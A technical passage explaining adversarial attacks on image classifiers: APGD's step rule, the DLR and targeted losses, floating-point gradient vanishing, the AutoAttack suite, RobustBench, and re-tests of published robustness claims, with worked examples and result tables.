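APGD still relies on hand-chosen constants, which are 2ε, the values of 0.75 for ρ and α, the factor of two, and the 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 that set the checkpoints. Croce and Hein explain the general shape of the schedule. It starts with a long exploration phase, and later checks can come more often because small steps bring frequent but small improvements. They used the same values for every data set, model and norm instead of tuning them to individual defences. The results are good evidence that these values work on many models, though the six exceptions are evidence that they don't work on all. The code lets users change ρ, but α is hard-coded in the update.

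For defences that use randomness, the tester must also decide how many gradients to average at each step. Croce and Hein used 20. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier whose internal units start in random states. They averaged over 20 samples when they ran the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. AutoAttack is the set of attacks Croce and Hein built around APGD. Their separate PGD test used 5 samples, 5 restarts and runs of 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. APGD's automatic step size removed the setting that had caused the most trouble, but readers still need to know the other settings to judge how thorough a test was.

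### Why the rule depends on the loss

APGD uses only the loss f to count the rises in Condition 1, track the best value in Condition 2 and choose the point to which it returns. Whether the model still classifies the image correctly doesn't affect the step size. Relying on the loss works as long as a higher loss means the image is closer to being misclassified, which isn't always true.

At image A, a four-class model might give the true class a probability of 0.40 and each of the other three 0.20. At image B, it might give the true class 0.47, another class 0.46 and the remaining two 0.07 between them. A tiny further change would make the model misclassify B, but A would need a larger one. Cross-entropy is nevertheless higher at A (−log 0.40 ≈ 0.92) than at B (−log 0.47 ≈ 0.76), so APGD would store A as its best point and, at the next halving, return to A and search there with smaller steps.

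A loss can also be flat. On a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero for almost every colour value, because the logits are so large that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. If the whole gradient is zero, the image doesn't move and the loss doesn't rise, so APGD halves the step at every checkpoint and restarts from the same point. With cross-entropy, all six versions of PGD, and APGD itself, left this model with a robust accuracy of 78.94%, compared with 81.30% on clean images. With the margin loss, plain PGD with a step of ε/10 lowered it to 40.37% and APGD lowered it to about 40%, so the choice of loss mattered far more here than the step rule.

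A defence that draws new random numbers each time causes a different problem, because the loss varies even when the image stays the same. When these fluctuations are larger than the real progress, the loss rises on roughly half of the steps. That is below the 75% threshold, so APGD will usually halve the step size whether or not the attack is making progress. The point it stores as the best may also have a high loss only because of the random draw. The released code makes the step direction less noisy by averaging the gradient over several draws, but its halving rule still uses the loss from the last draw alone.

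## 2020: changing the loss, and aiming at one class at a time

PGD and APGD with cross-entropy both failed on the CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues because the gradient was zero, and no step rule can use a zero gradient. Croce and Hein therefore changed the loss as well. They designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss and a targeted version of it, which targets one wrong class per run. APGD is called APGD-CE with cross-entropy, APGD-DLR with the DLR loss, and APGD-T with the targeted version.

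### How a confident model loses its gradient

A network converts its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the true class. If g_i stands for the gradient of the logit z_i with respect to the image, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,g_i - (1-p_y)\,g_y = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,(g_i - g_y).$$

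The second form follows because the probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_y is the total probability of the wrong classes. Each wrong class contributes the direction that raises its logit relative to the true class's logit, weighted by its probability. When the model is almost certain of the true class, all these weights are close to zero.

This hurts an l-infinity attack only when the gradient rounds to zero, because a gradient of 10⁻³⁰ has the same sign as a gradient of 10. Networks usually run in single precision, a 32-bit format whose smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Smaller results become zero (underflow), and the sign of zero is zero. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, report that the whole gradient vanishes when the highest logit exceeds the second-highest by about 103.28 in single precision, 16.64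 in half precision (16 bits) and 744.44 in double precision (64 bits).

In single precision, the computer rounds p_y to exactly 1 once the lead exceeds about 17, well before it reaches 103. The term with 1 − p_y then drops out, so the gradient still raises the wrong logits but no longer lowers the true one. The computed loss is also exactly 0, whatever the remaining probabilities are, so a move between two such images never counts as an increase under APGD's halving rule.

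A defence can have large logits even when nobody intended them to block an attack. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) traces the vanishing gradient to weights that keep growing during ordinary training. Once a model classifies a training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy, so training tends to keep enlarging them.

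Croce and Hein had already pointed out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) that the gradient becomes exactly zero at a finite scale of the logits, and that PGD then gets stuck.

### Dividing the logits by a constant

Dividing all of a model's logits by 10 doesn't change which one is highest. The model still classifies every image the same way, so it has the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy. A reliable attack should produce the same robust accuracy estimate before and after the division.

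Croce and Hein tried this on Atzmon's model, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. For each version they ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, at a budget of 0.031. With the original logits, PGD failed as before. Dividing the logits by a large enough constant restored the gradient, and the measured robust accuracy fell to a much more accurate value. (They published the results as a plot, without the individual numbers.)

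Yu and Xu later plotted the lead of the top logit for this same model, and it runs into the thousands, up to around 25,000. This is why the divisor has to be so large. Dividing a lead of 10,000 by 10 still leaves 1,000, far above the limit of 103, while dividing it by 1,000 leaves a harmless 10.

A tester could apply this fix to any model by hand, but they would first have to suspect a problem and then find a suitable constant, which would add another setting to tune for every defence.

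### The DLR loss

Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the true one, already avoids the exponentials that cause the underflow. Multiplying the logits by 10 still multiplies this loss by 10, however, and Croce and Hein noted that an extreme rescaling could "in principle" mask its gradient too. They divided it by a second difference between logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - z_m}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

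Here z_m is the highest wrong logit, while z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest of all the logits, whichever classes they belong to. Adding a constant β to every logit, or multiplying every logit by a positive constant α, doesn't change their order, and so

$$\frac{(z_y+\beta)-(z_m+\beta)}{(z_{\pi_1}+\beta)-(z_{\pi_3}+\beta)} = \frac{z_y-z_m}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

$$\frac{\alpha z_y-\alpha z_m}{\alpha z_{\pi_1}-\alpha z_{\pi_3}} = \frac{z_y-z_m}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

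The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the image correctly. It becomes positive when a wrong class scores higher than the true one.

An example model has four classes and outputs the logits (10, 6, 2, 1), where the first class is the true one. The table compares the losses before and after multiplying the logits by ten.

| | Logits (10, 6, 2, 1) | Logits (100, 60, 20, 10) |
|---|---|---|
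| Probability of the true class | 0.982 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| CE loss, exact | 0.0186 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| CE loss in single precision | 0.0186 | 0 |
| Margin loss | −4 | −40 |
| DLR loss | −4/8 = −0.5 | −40/80 = −0.5 |

Multiplying the logits by ten also doesn't change the gradient the attack receives from the DLR loss. For the original logits, the slopes of the loss are −0.0625 for the true class, +0.125 for the second class, −0.0625 for the third and 0 for the fourth. After the multiplication, these slopes are a tenth as large, but every logit changes ten times as much for the same change in the image, so the two effects cancel.

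The DLR loss also ranks images differently from cross-entropy. In the previous section's example, cross-entropy was higher at image A than at image B, although B was much closer to being misclassified. The DLR loss is −1 at A and about −0.008 at B (if B's two least likely classes have equal probabilities), so APGD-DLR would store B as its best point.

It is less clear how much scale weakens the plain margin loss. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) credits Croce and Hein with observing that this loss can fail severely on models with exceptionally large logits. Croce and Hein's own results don't support this for Atzmon's model, whose logits are extremely large. The margin loss reduced the model's accuracy to about 40%, while APGD-DLR reduced it only to 44.50%.

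### What the new loss changed

On other defences the DLR loss made a very large difference. In one experiment, Croce and Hein ran 100 iterations of PGD with each of the three losses on four CIFAR-10 models, with a budget of 8/255 and 1,000 test images. These are the robust accuracies (in %) for PGD with a fixed step of ε, followed by those for APGD:

| Model | PGD, CE | PGD, margin | PGD, DLR | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR |
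|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, first model | 61.8 | 58.9 | 45.9 | 59.0 | 45.9 |
| Wang and Zhang, second model | 72.3 | 69.0 | 42.1 | 70.8 | 41.0 |
| Zhang and Xu | 73.1 | 69.2 | 54.8 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Zhang and Wang | 65.7 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 64.4 | 52.7 |

DLR's advantage can't come only from avoiding underflow, because the margin loss avoids it too, yet DLR left accuracy 13 to 27 points lower than the margin loss did on three of the four models. Dividing the margin loss by a fixed number would have changed nothing, since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the advantage must come from how the denominator changes with the image. An attacker can raise the DLR loss either by bringing the second-highest logit closer to the highest or by pushing the third-highest down. Croce and Hein describe this as a bias towards points where the true class and one other class have nearly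 equal logits and the remaining logits are lower.

The DLR loss also needs large steps. With a step of ε/10, it was the weakest of the three losses on Wang and Zhang's first model, leaving 65.4% accuracy, against 63.4% for cross-entropy. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, twenty times that size. But on all four models, plain PGD with the DLR loss and a constant step of 2ε still beat APGD-DLR by 1.3 to 3.8 points, so the halving rule remained a weakness against such defences.

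The most extreme case was a model that Pang and colleagues had trained with a substitute for the cross-entropy loss. Its robust accuracy was 85.58% under APGD-CE but 0.49% under APGD-DLR. A tester who used only cross-entropy would have reported it as one of the most robust models in existence.

### One wrong class at a time

Like Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack, Croce and Hein's APGD-T aims each run at a single wrong class. The targeted DLR loss for a chosen wrong class t is

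$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The numerator now uses the target's logit, even if another wrong class has a higher one. The denominator is now the highest logit minus the average of the third- and fourth-highest. The old denominator would equal the numerator whenever the true class ranked first and the target third, so the loss would be −1 everywhere nearby and its gradient would be zero. For the logits (10, 6, 2, 1), the new denominator is 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. The loss is −0.47 when the attack targets the second class, −0.94 for the third and −1.06 for the fourth. Shifting or rescaling the logits leaves these values unchanged, for the same reason as before.

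The same logits show why an untargeted run can fail where a targeted one succeeds. Suppose that, within the budget, the second class can gain at most 3 points on the true class, which leaves it at least 1 point behind. The third class is 8 points behind but could gain 9. The untargeted DLR loss starts by raising the second class and pushing down the third, the only class that could win. It would switch to raising the third class only if that class overtook the second. Large steps or a lucky starting point may cause this, but nothing in the loss favors it. A run that targets the third class raises it from the first step.

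*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) describes APGD-T as a loop over all the wrong classes. That is accurate for CIFAR-10, which has nine of them. On data sets with more classes, Croce and Hein try only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. The code in Torchattacks shows the procedure for each batch of images:

1. Run the model on the clean images and set aside those it already misclassifies.
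2. For each remaining image, take the wrong class with the highest logit on the clean image as the target, and run APGD with the targeted DLR loss from a random starting point.
3. Save every image for which the model gave a wrong answer at any step of the run, and remove it from the batch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next class in the ranking, until no images or no targets are left.

The ranking always comes from the clean image, so the order of targets doesn't change during the attack. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly after every run. A run can succeed without reaching its target, for example if it aims at "truck" but makes the model answer "ship" for a picture of a cat.

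With 100 steps per run, an image that survives all nine targets takes 900 steps, while one that is misclassified on the first target takes at most 100. Most of the computing time therefore goes to images the attack fails to break, and a more robust model takes longer to test. Trying all 99 wrong classes of CIFAR-100 would take 9,900 steps per surviving image, and trying all 999 wrong classes of ImageNet would take 99,900. Stopping at nine targets saves computing time, but the attack never targets a class that the model initially ranks eleventh or lower. Torchattacks defaults to ten steps per run, so its nine targets get only 90 steps in total.

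On three CIFAR-10 models for which Croce and Hein printed both results, aiming at one class at a time lowered accuracy further than the untargeted attack. For a model by Song and colleagues, accuracy was 57.79% under untargeted APGD-DLR with five restarts and 56.51% under APGD-T. For the two versions of an ensemble defence by Pang and colleagues, it fell from 8.61% to 1.74% and from 0.26% to 0.01%. The 8.61% was a poor result for the DLR loss, since APGD-CE lowered the same model's accuracy to 3.53%.

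### Where the DLR loss is undefined, flat or unstable

The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs at least four. Early users who ran AutoAttack on data with fewer classes got an indexing error with no explanation. Later code checks the number of classes before it starts.

There is no easy fix for two-class models. Two logits have only one difference, and dividing it by itself gives −1 for every correctly classified image. Any loss that stays the same when two logits are shifted or rescaled can depend only on which of them is larger, so an attacker can't use it to measure whether an image is getting closer to the boundary. A tester with a two-class model has to use cross-entropy or the margin loss and monitor the size of the logits.

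The loss can also be constant with more classes. If the model gives the logits (5, 3, 2, 1) and the true class has logit 2, the DLR loss is −(2 − 5)/(5 − 2) = 1. It stays at exactly 1 while the true class ranks third, so its gradient is zero. This does no harm when attacking an ordinary model, because the image is already misclassified, but it matters when the attacker wants to push the image further past the boundary.

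Before the attack has succeeded, a near tie between the second- and third-largest logits can steer it in the wrong direction. With logits (10, 2, 1.9, 1), where the first class is the true one, the slope of the DLR loss is about +0.12 for the second class, −0.12 for the third and only −0.0015 for the true class. The attack therefore mostly pushes the second and third classes apart instead of closing the gap of 8 to the true class. If those two classes swap ranks, their slopes swap too, and the next step may undo the last one. If the top three logits are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and small changes in the image make the loss jump. The Torchattacks code adds 10⁻¹² to the denominator of the targeted loss, which prevents division by zero but doesn't smooth out the jumps.

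### Models on which cross-entropy does better

The first version of Croce and Hein's paper gives results for APGD-CE and APGD-DLR on 33 deterministic models. APGD-DLR was the stronger attack on 19 of them and APGD-CE on 14. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model is among the 14, with 44.56% accuracy under APGD-CE and 46.03% under APGD-DLR.

When cross-entropy did better, the gap was usually less than 1.5 points and never more than about 5, but when DLR did better, the gap reached 85 points. Someone who can run only one of the two untargeted attacks on an unfamiliar defence therefore takes a much smaller risk with DLR. Running both is better, because neither consistently does better than the other.

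Cross-entropy did better than the DLR loss in all nine tests of randomised defences, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. Croce and Hein argue that a single wrong answer isn't enough against such a model, because the random numbers change on each run and an image just past the decision boundary may be classified correctly the next time. Raising the cross-entropy always lowers the probability of the true class, even after the model has started to give a wrong answer, while the DLR loss can go flat at that point. The nine tests are weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be, because six of them concern three versions of one classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues. For these six, Croce and Hein attacked the version with the least randomness and reused the same adversarial examples on the other two.

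### The floating-point study of 2023

Three years later, Yu and Xu argued that underflow was only part of the numerical problem. Their histogram for the TRADES model on CIFAR-10 shows gaps of less than 10 between the top two logits, far too small to cause underflow in single precision, yet attacks using cross-entropy still overestimate this model's robustness. They blamed rounding errors, the small inaccuracies that come from calculating with a limited number of digits.

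To measure these errors, they rescaled the logits of a two-class problem so that the lead had a chosen value T, then calculated the relative error of the cross-entropy gradient in half precision. The error was smallest at T ≈ 1 and grew as T moved away from 1 in either direction, reaching 100% where underflow occurred. They then attacked the TRADES model with PGD, holding the lead at T in every iteration. The attack was strongest at roughly the values of T where the error was smallest.

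Their remedy, MIFPE ("minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on rescaled logits:

$$L_{\mathrm{MIFPE}}(z,y) = \mathrm{CE}\big(T z/\Delta,\; y\big), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_2}, \quad T \approx 1.$$

The attack treats the Δ in this formula as a constant when it computes the gradient. With T = 1, the logits (10, 6, 2, 1) become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.25), and so do the logits (100, 60, 20, 10). Like DLR, the loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, but every class still contributes to it.

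Yu and Xu compared the losses by running 100 iterations of PGD with momentum and a step size that falls steadily from 2ε to zero. The last column shows the lowest accuracy on the public leaderboard RobustBench, where the attacks used at least 4,900 iterations.

| CIFAR-10 model | CE | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
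| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Robustness library (Engstrom and colleagues) | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.25% |

MIFPE came close to the leaderboard values with a small fraction of the computation. On the last model, cross-entropy beat both margin and DLR, which Yu and Xu attribute to those two losses ignoring most of the logits. They also tried MIFPE inside APGD, where it lowered a model's accuracy to 40.49%, compared with 45.90% for the DLR loss. The caption names the TRADES model, but the figures only make sense for Atzmon's.

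Yu and Xu's results are more convincing than their explanation that rounding errors made the attack fail on the TRADES model. If that were the cause, the attack should have become much stronger in double precision, where rounding errors are hundreds of millions of times smaller than in single precision. When they tested this, the model's accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed. They concluded that extra precision is not a practical remedy, but the result is also evidence that rounding errors did not cause the failure.

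Rescaling the logits also makes the attack push toward several wrong classes at once instead of almost only the highest-scoring one, an effect unrelated to rounding. For the logits (10, 6, 2, 1), ordinary cross-entropy gives the second class about 98% of the total weight of the wrong classes in the gradient. After division by Δ = 4, its share is 60%, and the third and fourth classes have 22% and 17%. Yu and Xu found that attacks on the TRADES model got stronger as more logits contributed, but they increased the number of contributing logits by shrinking the scale, so the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect on rounding.

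## 2020 onwards: re-testing published defences, and why papers report APGD beside PGD

No version of APGD is the strongest attack on every model, so a tester who runs only one can overestimate a defence's robustness. Croce and Hein combined APGD with two attacks that work differently, fixed every setting in advance, and released the result as AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 published models and found that almost all were less robust than their papers had reported.

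### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The standard version runs these attacks, in this order:

1. APGD-CE, one untargeted run of 100 iterations.
2. APGD-T, nine runs of 100 iterations, one for each target class.
3. FAB-T, the targeted version of Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack, also with nine runs of 100 iterations.
4. Square Attack, one run of up to 5,000 queries to the model.

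APGD searches for any adversarial example inside the budget, while FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label and succeeds if that change fits the budget. At each step, FAB-T treats the boundary between the true class and the target class as flat and moves towards it. It uses gradients of the logits instead of the cross-entropy loss, so it can work on models where cross-entropy gradients vanish.

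Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses no gradients, so a defence that breaks the gradient doesn't stop it. The attack changes randomly chosen squares of the image, reads the model's scores, and keeps a change only if it makes a wrong answer more likely.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, explains that each attack is run only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model classifies 8,714 of the 10,000 clean test images correctly. APGD-CE is run on these and leaves 4,475 unbroken. After all four attacks, 4,404 are left. APGD-T alone would have left 4,428, so FAB-T and Square Attack broke at most about 24 images that the two APGD attacks missed.

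Running the attacks in sequence saves time, but it makes the later ones look weak, because they get only the hardest images. Comparing the attacks requires a separate mode that runs each one on the full test set. Croce and Hein's results from such runs show how much the best attack varies (robust accuracy in %, lower means a stronger attack):

| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
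|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Wang and Zhang, second model, CIFAR-10 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, three of the attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other, and combining all four lowers accuracy little further. On Wang and Zhang's model, APGD-T and FAB-T give similar accuracies but break partly different images, so the four attacks together bring accuracy more than two points lower than either alone. Xiao's defence makes the classifier's output jump as the image changes, so gradients are unreliable for finding adversarial images. FAB-T doesn't break any images on that model, while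 Square Attack does far better. Square Attack was also the best attack, or tied for best, on all nine MNIST models.

APGD-T was the most dependable of the four. It was always within 12 points of the best attack on the same model, while FAB-T fell short by as much as 59 points, Square Attack by 70 and APGD-CE by 89. *Less is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, later studied each component's contribution in detail.

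### The change of August 2020

The first version of AutoAttack used untargeted APGD-CE, APGD-DLR and FAB, with five restarts each, followed by Square Attack. In August 2020, Croce and Hein switched the DLR and FAB attacks to their targeted versions. The release notes, copied on ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack* page, give speed, accuracy and data sets with many classes as the reasons.

FAB scales poorly to many classes because its untargeted version needs the gradient of every class's logit at each iteration, which means ten gradients on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. FAB-T needs only the gradients for the true class and one target class, however many classes there are.

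The evidence that targeted attacks are more accurate comes from running targeted and untargeted versions on the same models. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted DLR attack was stronger on 35 of 36 models, and FAB-T beat FAB on 29 of 32. Some gaps were large, as on a model by Kim and Wang, where robust accuracy was 48.41% under untargeted APGD-DLR and 35.93% under APGD-T. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attacks, which ran for 900 steps (nine targets of 100 iterations) against 500 for the untargeted ones (five restarts of 100). However, the 400 extra steps probably don't explain a 12-point gap.

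On MNIST, the untargeted versions usually did better than the targeted ones, but Croce and Hein accepted this because Square Attack was stronger than both. They kept APGD-CE untargeted because it is widely used and works best on randomised defences.

The package has two other versions. AutoAttack+ runs both the targeted and the untargeted attacks, with five restarts for the untargeted ones, and takes much longer. The version for randomised models runs only untargeted APGD-CE and APGD-DLR. It omits targeted attacks and Square Attack, so its score is weaker evidence of robustness than a standard AutoAttack score.

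### What happened to the published claims

The re-test covered 49 deterministic models and nine tests of randomised ones, from 35 papers at recent conferences. AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than originally claimed for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. The drop was less than five points for 27 models, between five and ten for eight, and more than ten for 13, including eight that lost more than 30 points.

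The one exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy 0.03 points above the claim, a difference of three images in 10,000. Qin's team used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack nearly matched this result with 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 queries.

| Defence | Claimed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
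| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang, second model, CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues, MNIST | 64.25% | 0.00% |

Re-testing showed that the two defences with the highest published scores on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhang and Xu's and Wang and Zhang's, were less robust than Mądry's model from 2018. Carmon's defence, which adds extra unlabelled images to adversarial training, moved up to first place.

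All nine results for randomised defences fell as well, seven of them by more than ten points. The noisiest version of Grathwohl's classifier fell from 47.6% to 9.92%, but the size of this drop is approximate because Croce and Hein had to estimate the classifier's claimed values from published tables at other budgets.

A single run of APGD-CE, which is close to what many of the original papers had done with PGD, brought accuracy below the published claim on only 21 of the 49 deterministic models. APGD-T, which uses a different loss and a separate run for each target class, did so on 45. Those two changes therefore exposed many more overestimates than the automatic step size did alone.

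The comparison has some weaknesses, though they couldn't account for a drop from 64% to zero. A few of the original papers reported results on only part of the test set. Croce and Hein also had to retrain some models from the authors' code. Several authors didn't reply or couldn't supply a model, and their missing defences may have been better or worse than the ones tested.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, since its scores are only upper bounds. For a few models, a proven lower bound limits how large the error can be. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained an MNIST network so that its robustness would be easy to prove, and the proof covers 93.32% of the test images. Under AutoAttack, the network still classified 93.96% correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network has a proven value of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%. AutoAttack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage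 points on MNIST and 0.40 on CIFAR-10. However, networks trained for easy proofs may also be easy to attack, so the error needn't be as small for other defences.

Croce and Hein did not claim that AutoAttack was the best possible attack. They proposed it as the minimal test for any new defence.

### How RobustBench made AutoAttack the common test

In October 2020, the leaderboard RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. Croce and colleagues wanted to avoid two problems with earlier comparisons. One site had collected claims of robustness and relied on volunteers to attack them, but volunteers didn't do so often enough. Researchers designing new attacks also kept testing them on the same few models from Mądry's team and the TRADES paper, and some attacks may have become specialised to those models.

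RobustBench sets the l-infinity perturbation budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. If anyone finds a stronger attack, they also report the lower robust accuracy it gives. The software warns of signs that AutoAttack may be unreliable on a particular model. By their 2021 paper, the maintainers had more than 120 evaluations and offered over 80 of the models for download.

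To be listed on the leaderboard, a model must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack works reliably on them. These restrictions make the ranking more trustworthy, but a defence's absence from it is not evidence that the defence is weak.

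The new standard also changed what people reported. In the list of results that ecosyste.ms reproduces, many of the robust accuracies claimed in papers from late 2020 nearly match AutoAttack's measurements. Gowal's team claimed 65.87% for their largest model, and AutoAttack measured 65.88%. According to RobustBench, the team had used AutoAttack together with MultiTargeted in their own evaluation. Jin and Rinard, who posted their defence in March 2020, the same month as AutoAttack, had claimed 71.22%, but AutoAttack measured 1.35%.

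Agreement of this kind means that the authors ran the standard test correctly. It isn't an independent check of robustness, because both figures come from the same attacks.

On 2 April 2026, these models led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for the l-infinity norm:

| Rank | Network and extra training data | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
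| 2 | The same network with a "MeanSparse" operator added after training | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8, 300 million synthetic images | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

The ranking follows the last column. The second model isn't first because an attack adapted to its extra operator lowered its score by about two points. Carmon's model, the best at this budget in the 2020 re-test, was in 36th place with 59.53%. The leader is about 14 points better, but it still classifies one test image in five correctly only when the image isn't attacked.

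### Why plain PGD stays in the tables

Despite these results, new papers still include a PGD column, partly because PGD takes much less computation than AutoAttack. A common test, PGD-20, runs PGD for 20 steps. If every attack fails on an image, AutoAttack needs 95 times as many gradient-based iterations, plus 5,000 queries. A researcher who wants to check a model after every round of training can run PGD-20 each time, but usually not AutoAttack.

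PGD is also part of how most robust models come into being. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, trained their models on images attacked with ten steps of PGD. They also used PGD-10 to decide which version of each model to keep from up to 120 rounds of training. A PGD column therefore shows how well a model does against roughly the attack it trained on. (They made the selection on the test images, which can make the PGD scores look slightly too good.)

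Older papers often have no AutoAttack score, and their models may no longer be available. A PGD result with the same budget and settings allows some comparison with those papers.

The last reason is that the gap between PGD and a stronger attack is itself informative. A gap of a few points is normal. In Croce and Hein's re-test, Mądry's CIFAR-10 model scored 0.5 points higher under APGD-CE than under APGD-T, Carmon's 2.2 points higher and one by Rice and colleagues 3.6 points higher, but Zhang and Xu's model scored 34 points higher. A gap that large means that the weaker attack missed many adversarial examples, and the tester should find out why.

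### A worked example: GAIR-AT and ARoW

Yang and colleagues compared their method, ARoW, with several others, including geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIR-AT), by Zhang and colleagues. ARoW and GAIR-AT both focus training on vulnerable images, but in different ways.

GAIR-AT counts how many PGD steps it takes to make the model misclassify a training image. If that number is κ, with a maximum of T, the image's weight in the training loss is

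$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1+\tanh\big(5\,(1-2\kappa/T)\big)\Big).$$

With T = 10, an image that the model already misclassifies has a weight of almost 1. The weight is 0.98 if the attack needs three steps to cause a misclassification, 0.5 if it needs five and 0.02 if it needs seven. An image that the model still classifies correctly after all ten steps has a weight of about 0.00005, so it has almost no influence on training.

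ARoW never drops an image in this way. It trains on the clean images and adds a penalty for each one:

$$2\lambda\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,\hat{x})\big)\,\big(1-p(y\,|\,\hat{x})\big).$$

Here x̂ is the attacked version of the image x, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes the model's class probabilities. The last factor is large when the model assigns the true class y a low probability on the attacked image. TRADES uses a similar penalty without this factor. The number λ scales the penalty, and Yang and colleagues used λ = 3 for this comparison.

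They trained both methods on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, a WideResNet-34-10, and attacked the results in several ways. The "APGD" column uses cross-entropy:

| Method | Clean | PGD | APGD | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIR-AT | 85.44% | 67.27% | 63.14% | 46.48% | 49.35% | 55.19% |
| ARoW | 87.65% | 58.38% | 56.07% | 55.17% | 56.69% | 63.50% |

Under PGD, GAIR-AT is ahead by 8.9 points. Under APGD-DLR, it is behind by 8.7. The standard errors are at most 0.2 points, so random variation between training runs can't explain the reversal. GAIR-AT's robust accuracy is therefore at most 46.48%, whatever PGD found. (The full AutoAttack lowers it slightly further, to 46.41%, and ARoW's to 55.15%.)

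Switching from PGD to APGD with the same loss lowers GAIR-AT's score by 4.1 points, and changing the loss to DLR lowers it by another 16.7. About four fifths of the overestimate therefore comes from the loss. Square Attack, in the last column, also beats both cross-entropy attacks, which is one of the warning signs on Athalye and colleagues' list. On ARoW, Square Attack is the weakest attack, as expected when gradients are useful.

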